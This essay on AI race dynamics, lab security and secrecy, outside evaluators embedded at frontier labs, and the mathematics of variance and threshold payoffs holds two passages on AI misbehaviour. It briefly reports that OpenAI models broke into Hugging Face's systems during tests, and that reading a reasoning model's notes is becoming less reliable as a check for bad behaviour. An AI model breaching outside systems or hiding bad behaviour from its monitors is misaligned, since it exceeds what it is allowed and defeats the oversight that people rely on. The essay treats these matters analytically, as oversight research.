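*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about sharing research. It models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much of its computing each lab uses for research, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 per cent. If every lab publishes each finding immediately,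 all three choose the slow pace without a rule.

When the three labs share their discoveries, they slow down for two reasons. No lab can get ahead by working faster, because its rivals receive whatever it discovers. Each discovery also makes all three labs' models more dangerous instead of just one lab's, so a lab that speeds up adds more to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its own business.

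Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly because they imagine different degrees of openness. In Bostrom's scenario, rivals share enough to stay close in the race, but one can still win by continuing while another pauses. In Gan's ideal case, labs share every advance, so there is nothing to win. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. Bostrom's problem returns if a lab can keep even a small advance to itself, so partial openness might be worse than either extreme.

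Gan's figure of 69 months is also not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the model so that racing labs would use half their computing power for research.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement to stay out of one dangerous technology. Hidden progress threatens any such pact. According to Gan's summary of work by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can conceal their capabilities.

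### When a security measure pays for itself

A company deciding whether to tighten its security has the narrower problem of weighing a certain delay against the possible loss of lead time from theft. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that theft could cancel some of a lead that took enormous investment to build.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 24 months of work ahead and a security measure slows it by 10 per cent. The work then takes 24/0.9 = 26.7 months, which shortens the lab's lead by about 2.7 months. If a theft would shorten the lead by 9 months, the measure breaks even when it reduces the chance of theft by 2.7/9, or about 30 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 50 to 20 per cent would be just enough, but eliminating a 20 per cent chance would not be.

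| Case | Cost of the measure | Lead lost if thieves succeed | Break-even cut in the chance of each theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 2.7 months | 9 months | 30 points |
| Security slows work by 5% | 1.3 months | 9 months | 14 points |
| Security slows work by 20% | 6 months | 9 months | 67 points |
| Rival would need 18 months to find the secrets itself | 2.7 months | 18 months | 15 points |
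| Rival can use only half of what it steals | 2.7 months | 4.5 months | 59 points |
| Thieves have two chances, each costing 9 months | 2.7 months | 18 months in all | 15 points |

The result depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which nobody has measured. If the slowdown were more than about 27 per cent, the measure would cause a delay of more than 9 months, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it prevented a theft that was otherwise certain.

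Protection can be worth more or less against a slower rival, depending on why the rival is slow. If it is slow at research, stolen work saves it more time, so protection is worth more. A rival that is slow because it lacks chips or engineers can do less with what it steals, which makes protection less valuable. When security delays the lab's products, it also delays a rival that relies on distilling them, so the lab loses less of its lead.

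A second theft of new secrets strengthens the case for security, but a second attempt on the same secret may not, because a moderate improvement to poor security may do very little against a persistent attacker. Suppose a measure lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds from 90 to 60 per cent. Over two attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 99 to 84 per cent. That is a drop of 15 points, half the reduction the lab needs. If the measure instead lowers the chance for each attempt from 50 to 20 per cent, the chance over two attempts falls from 75 to 36 per cent, which is more than enough.

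The calculation also treats every month of lead as equally valuable. A lab that needs a six-month lead to finish its safety work would care much more about its lead shrinking from seven months to five than from twenty to eighteen.

### Assumptions that could be checked

All the race models simplify heavily, but researchers could check some of their assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each bit of safety slows a lab by the same amount. That is doubtful, since RLHF made language models both better behaved and more useful. A company could record how many days each precaution added to its recent launches. If a few precautions caused most of the delay, a lab in a close race could keep nearly all the others and lose little time.

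These models also assume that teams' capabilities are unrelated. AI labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their capabilities are probably closer together than they would be if they were unrelated. Public knowledge of capabilities does the most harm in close races, so this assumption may make openness look safer than it is.

Both they and Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race with one finish line. So far, AI companies have raced from one release to the next, and a company that loses one round can win another. That should make losing less frightening and cutting corners less attractive, unless companies come to believe that a particular round will be the last.

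Most race models assume that rivals either know about a lab's capability or don't, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) rivals see it only after a delay, when the lab puts the AI system into use. Companies could measure that delay from their own records by comparing the date a system first reached some capability with the date they released it.

Decisiveness is harder to measure. Researchers could count how often the lab with the most computing power and staff was first to reach a new ability. If that lab was nearly always first, decisiveness would be high and close rivals would have more reason to hide their exact progress. But there have been few big advances to count, and the labs keep many of the figures secret.

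Experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A company's board may act differently from volunteers playing for small sums.

How often labs repeat each other's failures may be the easiest thing to check. Two labs could give an auditor confidential lists of the experiments they had abandoned, and the auditor could publish only the proportion that appeared on both. If half of the experiments overlapped, the labs could save a great deal of computing by trading their lists, but they would save little if only 5 per cent did.

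## The dispute over building the most advanced AI in secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and both think AI may soon take over much of the work of improving AI. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired, wants American companies to guard their models and methods like military secrets. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks that building the most advanced systems in secret would be dangerous and wrong. Their positions are partly compatible, because Aschenbrenner mainly fears that rivals will get the technology, while Kokotajlo mainly fears that the public won't know what it can do.

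### The case for locking down the labs

In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing the weights of an American company's model that can do AI research by itself. China could then automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and both countries would race ahead without stopping for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave reasonable time for precautions, but one to two months would leave none.

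He conceded that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not have helped China much. But he thought companies had to start building security that could withstand a state at once, because it takes years and they were already inventing the methods for later models. He estimated that having those methods could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. By comparison, American export controls on chips perhaps triple what Chinese labs pay for computing.

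Aschenbrenner thinks companies can protect such methods because only dozens of people need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works. He points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, since trading firms don't sell access to their strategies to the public, and foreign intelligence services are probably less interested in them.

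Some object that security would slow American labs. He replies that it is better to keep 90 per cent of their speed as a national advantage than to have everything stolen and keep none. The size of that advantage depends on how fast rivals could move without stealing. Suppose better techniques would triple what American labs get out of their computing each year, and security slows this progress by a tenth, cutting the yearly factor from 3 to about 2.7. The Americans would pull ahead by about a third each year if Chinese labs could manage only a factor of 2 by themselves, but security would gain them no lead in technique if Chinese labs could manage 2.7.

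Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, because they had stopped publishing their best work. In 2026 the leading Chinese models were usually only three to eight months behind. Leaks could explain the short gap, and he had predicted that the secrets would leak within 12 to 24 months. But the gap doesn't show that he was right about the cause, because Chinese labs could have come just as close by discovering the methods independently or distilling American models.

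### The case against hiding the best systems

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new ability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects fear of competitors, a public backlash and being told to stop to make them wait longer with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task.

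If a company built the most advanced AI in secret, a few dozen people inside it would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of the insiders' concerns to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, who might leak information.

The number of reviewers can greatly affect whether a hidden flaw is found. If each reviewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, thirty reviewers have about a 26 per cent chance between them, and three hundred have about a 95 per cent chance. Real reviewers are less independent, because colleagues with the same training and assumptions tend to miss the same things. That is a reason to include even a few outsiders. At Oak Ridge, for example, it took a visitor to notice the danger from the uranium.

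Kokotajlo also worries that even if the system works perfectly, the few people who control it could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid being tried for risks they took earlier. Aschenbrenner's plan might increase this danger, since he thinks only something close to a government project could keep the weights from a determined China. He would presumably reply that leaving the weights unprotected could give the Chinese government the same power.

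Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects China to find out what is happening whether or not Americans do. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

The comparison supports his claim that a rival state would know a project existed. But it doesn't show that the state would get all the weights and methods it needed to copy the results, and Aschenbrenner's argument is about those weights and methods. A government could therefore accept much of both arguments by protecting the technology and publishing what the AI can do.

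### Would the disclosures help competitors?

Kokotajlo proposes something like this compromise. Once a company's models reached a certain level, it would publish the best scores achieved by any of its models, including unreleased ones. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough, and let employees criticise that argument in public without asking permission.

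Critics answer that other American companies, which don't have spies as the Soviet Union did, would learn a lot from this. A sudden jump in a competitor's scores would suggest to these companies that a new approach was working, and would help them raise money to look for it. OpenAI's launch of o1 supports the critics, since DeepSeek might have started on its own reasoning model sooner if OpenAI had published o1's scores months before releasing it.

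Competitors could also distill the models that outside researchers were testing, but this is probably easier to limit. The accounts in Anthropic's complaint about three Chinese labs averaged about 670 exchanges each. If ten thousand researchers made that many and one in a hundred was secretly working for the same competitor, that competitor would get about 67,000 exchanges, less than half the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek alone. The company that built the model could also check a sample of the conversations, although it might struggle to tell a researcher testing for dangerous behaviour from someone who wanted it.

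Another objection is that if the most careful company publishes the most, information flows from careful companies to reckless ones. A rule requiring every American company to publish would reduce this problem, but foreign labs could still read the results without publishing their own.

Kokotajlo accepts that dangerous people would learn some things sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials exaggerate this risk, and that having between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower examining the systems would justify it. Nobody has measured how much such disclosures would speed up competitors. If competitors gained a few weeks, his proposal looks good, but if they gained six months, the leading company could lose all the lead time it had for safety work.

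### Could better security make things worse?

A forum post, *Hot Take*, questions whether labs should become more secure at all, arguing that each improvement in security makes racing a little more attractive. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit much from training one, so only philanthropists would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI might dominate everyone else, so they would all have a strong reason to invest and race.

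The post's author also notices a problem with the argument. States could probably steal the leading companies' models already, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion.

One possible explanation is that theft costs the owner much less than the argument assumes. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $30 billion if nobody steals it, or $8 billion if someone does. Investors expect a profit unless the chance of theft is above about 91 per cent. Cutting the chance from 95 to 80 per cent would persuade them to invest, but cutting it from 50 to 20 per cent would only increase a profit they already expected. A spy agency that uses a stolen model for espionage takes no customers from the developer, and a newer model soon replaces the stolen one. Some companies publish their weights and keep investing.

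Higher expected profits could still attract more money. Companies spent more on research when American states made noncompete agreements easier to enforce. But research spending also rose when the law required companies to publish patent applications sooner, so better protection doesn't always lead to more investment.

Security could also make a race more frightening, since the loser could no longer catch up by stealing. But in several of the race models, close races are the most dangerous, and a theft that brings a rival level with the leader creates one. *Hot Take* also deliberately leaves out misuse, which it acknowledges makes the case for security much stronger. Measures that stop criminals but not states would do a lot to prevent misuse and probably little to encourage a race between governments. So although the argument fairly warns of side effects, it is a weak reason to leave weights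 unprotected.

### Who the secrets are kept from

Much of the dispute is about who should know what a company is building. The company's reasons for secrecy, and the drawbacks of that secrecy, depend on whom it keeps the information from.

| Audience | Main reason to hide things from them | Main cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states | They could use the technology for espionage or weapons | Agreements to slow down are harder to check |
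| Rival firms | They could copy methods or speed up | They may repeat the same dangerous mistakes |
| Regulators | They might leak, or stop the project | Nobody with legal power can step in |
| The public | Rivals read whatever the public reads | People can't object or prepare |
| A company's own staff | Some of them may be spies or talk too much | Fewer people can spot errors |

A company that says it is protecting secrets from China may also be avoiding questions from regulators. The simplest way to tell is to ask whether the information it withholds would help China build anything.

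In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its most capable model on 15 July was "Model 2", which it used only internally and which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The public learned from this that Anthropic's capabilities were ahead of its released models. Competitors would already have assumed that it had something better in development, so the disclosure gave them little new information.

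### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's employees are often the first to see a danger, and they also know enough to do serious harm by leaking. OpenAI had to deal with both facts after July 2026, when it revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during tests. It asked METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, to investigate.

Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy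 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct. The company did not publish specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for the way he had done it. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email.

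Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that Wang had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

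Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, because someone can break a rule about confidential information while honestly trying to do their job. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, which makes an honest mistake more likely and the claim of "clear policies" harder to believe.

The effect on the remaining staff depends less on who is right. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably talk to evaluators less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would not weaken the company's secrecy, and would make real breaches easier to prove.

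### Evaluators inside the companies

By using outside evaluators, a lab can have more people check its work without telling everyone about it. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

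Transluce has six weeks to study how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. But they can't publish results about internal models, and OpenAI may ask them to remove other confidential information. The board's safety committee will get the full findings.

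Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

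Some of these limits make sense for security. An evaluator who could read every internal message would be as useful to a foreign intelligence service as a senior researcher. The rule about conversations with staff is harder to justify on security grounds, because OpenAI can already ask for confidential information to be removed before publication. An employee worried about safety may say nothing if the company has to know about the conversation.

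METR had already spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, and OpenAI isn't paying Transluce. An unpaid evaluator has one less reason to be lenient, but it still has a reason if it wants to be invited back.

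Government evaluators would not need an invitation from AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place them inside the companies, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article by the publication Transformer. They could report to officials with the power to act. But they would also give foreign spies more people to target, and the government doesn't always protect its own secrets well.

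### Facts that can be separated from methods

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of how much a company can disclose safely. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could disclose the removal and describe the kinds of evidence removed.

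METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. These figures could matter a great deal to a regulator, but they would not help a competitor train a better model. However, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

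Anthropic's statements show why such access is worth having. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Publishing this doubt would not have revealed a training method, so the need to protect methods can't explain why Anthropic didn't share it with the public.

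METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that report that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May METR (2026) had been harsher about the February report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small and vaguely worded staff survey. A few outsiders can evidently find weaknesses that a company's own reviewers missed or accepted.

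Test scores, descriptions of accidents and the conclusions of a safety case are usually safe to publish, though a jump in scores can encourage rivals. Training data, code and the way a company rewards its models during training are the methods themselves, so only trusted evaluators should see them.

The Astra dispute is a harder case. Developers check a reasoning model partly by reading the notes it writes while it works, and Korbak and colleagues warn that this check is becoming less reliable. If a new design is the cause, explaining the problem fully could reveal the design to competitors. An evaluator could still publish how often the notes failed to reveal bad behaviour in tests, and whether they failed more often than the previous model's notes did.

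## When more variance raises the chance of a good outcome

Developing AI in secret may make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, as Bostrom suggested. Whether this wider spread is good or bad depends on how much each outcome is worth and on whether someone who fails can try again.

### How the value of outcomes curves

Variance is a rough way to compare risks. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proposed a stricter one based on the mean-preserving spread, which moves some probability from the middle of a distribution to both ends while keeping the average the same. If one project earns 10 for certain and another is equally likely to earn 4 or 16, the second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, because its outcomes are more spread out but still average 10.

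Suppose one project earns 10 for certain and another is equally likely to earn 4 or 16. Someone who values every unit equally will not care which they get. But if each extra unit is worth less than the one before, the graph of value against earnings curves downward and the spread does harm. For example, if value is the square root of earnings, the certain 10 is worth 3.16 and the gamble is worth 2 or 4, an average of 3. If each extra unit is worth more than the one before, the graph curves upward and the spread helps. If value is the square of earnings, the certain 10 is worth 100 and the gamble is worth 16 or 256, an average of 136.

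The general rule is Jensen's inequality. When the value curve bends downward, the average value of a gamble is never more than the value of its average outcome, and when the curve bends upward, it is never less. For a gamble with equal chances of 4 and 16, the average value is the height at 10 of a straight line joining the curve's points at 4 and 16. A curve that bends downward passes above the line there, and one that bends upward passes below it.

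Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that the rule holds for any starting distribution. A mean-preserving spread has the same effect as following each possible outcome with another bet that neither gains nor loses on average. If value curves downward, each of these bets lowers expected value or leaves it unchanged, so the spread does too.

Someone who can discard bad results often benefits from more variance. A project equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 is worth 0 on average. If a company can abandon the project for free once it learns the result, it gets either 0 or 10, an average of 5. If the possible results were −20 and +20, the average would be 10. A donor writing as simon on the Effective Altruism Forum favours variance when losses are small and limited but gains could be very large. The donor thinks this argument is weaker for work that could backfire, such as political lobbying or AI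 safety research that leads to more dangerous AI, because nobody can discard the harm.

A gamble can have a higher variance than another with the same average without being a mean-preserving spread of it. Suppose option A has a 90% chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing, while option B has a 95% chance of paying 8 and otherwise pays 28. Both average 9, and B has about twice the variance. A cautious person who values money by its square root prefers B, because it never pays less than 8. Another cautious person, who has no use for anything above 10, prefers A. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that if two gambles have the same average and neither is a spread of the other, some two cautious people will rank them differently.

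### Clearing a bar

Under a threshold payoff, all that matters is whether the result passes a bar, as with the traveller who had to reach the airport before the gate closed. A graph of the payoff against the result is flat up to the bar, jumps, and is flat again, so it doesn't curve consistently in either direction. More spread can therefore help when the average result is below the bar and hurt when it is above.

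For a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the calculation is short. Call the bar *t*, the average µ and the standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average. The chance of clearing the bar depends only on (*t* − µ)/σ, which is how many standard deviations the bar is above the average. The smaller this number, the better the chance. With the bar at 0, the results are:

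| Average | Standard deviation | Where the bar lies | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 standard deviation above the average | 16% |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 above | 31% |
| −1.5 | 2 | 0.75 above | 23% |
| +1 | 1 | 1 below | 84% |
| +1 | 2 | 0.5 below | 69% |

Doubling the spread of possible outcomes nearly doubles the chance of clearing the bar for someone whose average is −1, but lowers it by 15 percentage points for someone whose average is +1.

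A person below the bar can even gain from a choice that is worse on average. The gamble with an average of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 succeeds 23 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the safer choice with an average of −1. With that spread, the gamble is the better choice as long as its average is above −2. But if outcomes are normally distributed, someone whose average is below the bar can reach a 50 per cent chance only by raising the average, however wide the spread.

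Often people can raise either the average or the spread, but not both. MacIver, in *Another take on high variance strategies*, works out which helps more. If the bar is more than one standard deviation above the average, a small increase in the spread helps more than an equal increase in the average. If the bar is closer than that, raising the average helps more. Suppose the bar is 0, the average is −2 and the standard deviation is 1, which gives a 2.3 per cent chance of clearing the bar. Raising the average by 0.1 lifts the chance to 2.9 per cent, and raising the standard deviation by 0.1 lifts it to 3.5 per cent. Starting from an average of −0.5, where the chance is 31 per cent, the same two changes lift it to 34 and 32 per cent.

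MacIver adds that the same rule applies to a group of people working separately. The post's formula gives the chance that everyone clears the bar, although its text describes the chance that at least one person does. The rule is right in both cases, because both chances rise as the bar gets fewer standard deviations away.

The same reasoning favours less variance when the average outcome is already above the threshold. In 1952 Roy proposed that investors choose the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster, according to *Comment* (2009). Suppose disaster means losing more than 10 per cent in a year. A fund that returns 10 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a disaster about one year in 44. A fund that returns 5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, has one about every 740 years. By Roy's rule the second fund is better, although its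 average return is half as large.

These results depend on the symmetrical shape of the normal distribution. Suppose the bar is 0 and a safe option always gives −1, while a risky option gives −0.5 nine times in ten and −5.5 otherwise. The risky option has the same average and more variance, but it never clears the bar. More variance helps someone whose average is below the bar only if some of the possible outcomes are above it.

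Biologists apply the threshold rule to animals looking for food. A bird that needs 20 seeds to survive the night should avoid a patch that always gives 15 and try one that gives 5 or 25. If it needs only 12, it should choose the steady patch. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes an experiment by Caraco and colleagues in which small birds called yellow-eyed juncos preferred the variable option when they were short of energy and the steady one otherwise. But the evidence from other animals is mixed, according to *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*. The rats in that study avoided risky patches when the next patch was close and had no preference when it was far away.

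An animal that is extremely hungry or extremely well fed should also be nearly indifferent to risk, since hardly any gamble would change whether it survives. If success requires a result five standard deviations above the average, doubling the spread of outcomes raises the chance of success from about one in 3.5 million to about one in 160. Success becomes thousands of times more likely, but failure is still almost certain.

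### A gambler who must reach a target

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who can place many bets and choose the size of each. As Shepp (2009) retells it, the gambler owes money to the mafia, who will kill anyone who doesn't repay in full. Suppose the debt is $100, the gambler has $25, and the casino offers even-money bets with a 40 per cent chance of winning.

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy gives the gambler a better chance than bold play, which means staking everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. The gambler stakes $25 and, after a win, stakes the resulting $50. The gambler needs two wins in a row to pay the debt, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

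Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, compares this with staking the same amount every time. If *r* is the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it, and the gambler starts with *x* stakes and needs *a*, the chance of success is (*r*^*x* − 1)/(*r*^*a* − 1). Here *r* is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With stakes of $25, *x* is 1 and *a* is 4, so the chance is 0.5/4.06, or about 12 per cent. Smaller stakes are much worse, unless the odds favour the gambler:

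| Stake | Wins 40% of bets | Wins 50% | Wins 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as is useful | 16% | 25% | 36% |
| $25 | 12% | 25% | 42% |
| $5 | 0.2% | 25% | 87% |
| $1 | About one in 16 trillion | 25% | Over 99.9% |

Small stakes do worse at bad odds because they require more betting, and each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average. The bold gambler stakes $25 and, 40 per cent of the time, goes on to stake another $50, for an average total of $45. The average loss is therefore $9, which leaves $16 of the original $25. Since the gambler ends with either $100 or nothing, an average of $16 means a 16 per cent chance of success. The gambler who always stakes $25 places about two and a half bets on average, staking about $63 in all, and is left with about $12 on average, which means a 12 per cent chance of success.

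When the odds favour the gambler, small bets are better, because more betting brings in more money on average and small stakes let the gambler recover from a run of bad luck. In every column of the table the gambler starts $75 short, but one who wins 60 per cent of bets should make the smallest bets possible. The threshold rule is therefore limited, because being far below the threshold is a reason to bet boldly only if small bets can't be expected to reach it.

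*Continuous-Time Red and Black* extends this result to someone whose fortune changes continuously. At each moment the person should choose the option with the largest µ/σ², where µ is the average rate of gain and σ² is the variance. If every option loses money on average, µ is negative and a larger variance makes an option better by bringing the ratio closer to zero. If µ is positive, a larger variance makes the ratio smaller and the option worse.

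A deadline can force even a gambler with good odds to be bold. A gambler who wins 60 per cent of bets but only has time for two must stake everything on both, and succeeds 36 per cent of the time. When the odds are bad, a deadline changes little, because bold play finishes quickly anyway. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* confirms that bold play is still the best strategy at bad odds when there is a deadline.

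When the size of bets is limited, staking slightly less than the maximum can be better. Schweinsberg (2004) describes such a case in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Suppose the casino allows bets of at most $30, and a gambler with $49 wants to reach $100. If the gambler stakes $30 and loses, the remaining $19 can grow to only $98 with three wins. If the gambler stakes $29 and loses, the remaining $20 can reach $100 with three wins. When wins are rare enough, needing one fewer outweighs any other difference between the two bets. Schweinsberg also cites a proof by Dubins that bold play may not be best if the odds depend on how much money the gambler has.

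Real decision-makers seldom know their odds exactly. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that do nearly as well as the best possible one whatever the true odds are. The best strategies for good and bad odds are opposites, but a gambler can learn a lot about the odds from tiny bets that cost almost nothing.

### Several attempts at the same thing

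When several people try to solve a problem, sometimes only the best result matters, and sometimes only the worst does. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named these the "best-shot" and "weakest-link" rules. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with a city under attack. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. If it has one wall of uneven height, the attackers will climb over the lowest point.

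Adding laboratories to the search for a vaccine raises the chance that one is found, but it can also raise the chance of an accident. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent, and everyone can then use its vaccine. But if each laboratory also keeps samples of the virus and has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting it escape in a given year, the chance of at least one escape that year is almost 10 per cent.

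If *n* independent attempts are drawn from one normal distribution with mean µ and standard deviation σ, the best result averages µ + *k*σ and the worst averages µ − *k*σ, where *k* grows with the number of attempts. It is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. MacIver points out in *The virtue of high variance approaches* that *k* is above 1 from four attempts onwards, so raising the standard deviation improves the best result, on average, by more than raising the mean by the same amount.

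Suppose ten teams are designing an engine. A conventional approach produces designs that score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and an experimental approach produces designs that score 45 on average with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten conventional designs would score about 65, and the best of ten experimental designs about 76. If the teams were instead making ten engines for an aircraft that needed all ten to work, they should compare the worst scores, which would be about 35 for the conventional approach and 14 for the experimental one.

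The advantage of the experimental approach depends on the teams failing for different reasons. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory, they may all fail. When the correlation between their results is 0.75, ten attempts improve the best result only half as much as ten independent attempts would. The approach also requires that someone can recognise the best result and that the failures do no harm.

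Hirshleifer found that people are especially likely to contribute too little when only the best effort counts, because each hopes that someone else will succeed. The problem is milder under the weakest-link rule, where one person's neglect can undo everyone else's work. But Varian shows that adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable if they differ in how burdensome they find the effort. A larger group is more likely to include someone who will do very little.

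A single organisation can also make its attempts one after another and stop when it has a good enough result. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives an example of a company choosing between two technologies, of which it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes a year, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and Omega alone 19.7, yet the company should try Omega first.

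A company that starts with Omega saves the cost of developing Alpha if Omega works, and can still develop Alpha if it fails. A company that starts with Alpha and gets the lower result will want to try Omega anyway. Starting with Omega is worth 56.3 and starting with Alpha is worth 55.9. The difference is small, but it shows that starting with the better project isn't always best.

In general, Weitzman gives each project a reservation price, the guaranteed sum at which the company would be indifferent between taking the money and trying the project with that sum as a fallback. The company should try the project with the highest reservation price first. Omega's is about 58.0 and Alpha's is about 55.8, so it should try Omega before Alpha. A wider spread of results can raise the reservation price but not lower it, because the company can ignore a bad result and take the guaranteed sum instead.

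The advantage disappears if a failed attempt can destroy the alternatives. Weitzman's formula also covers projects that might cause an accident, ending the search and wiping out every reward. If Omega had just a 1 per cent chance of such an accident, its reservation price would fall slightly below Alpha's, and the company should start with Alpha.

### When the only outcomes are survival and ruin

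Some outcomes have only two possible values, such as survival and ruin, and then only the probability of survival matters. Suppose one plan has a 50 per cent chance of survival, and another has either a 20 or an 80 per cent chance, with equal probability, depending on facts that nobody can check in time. The second plan's overall chance is also 50 per cent, so neither plan is better.

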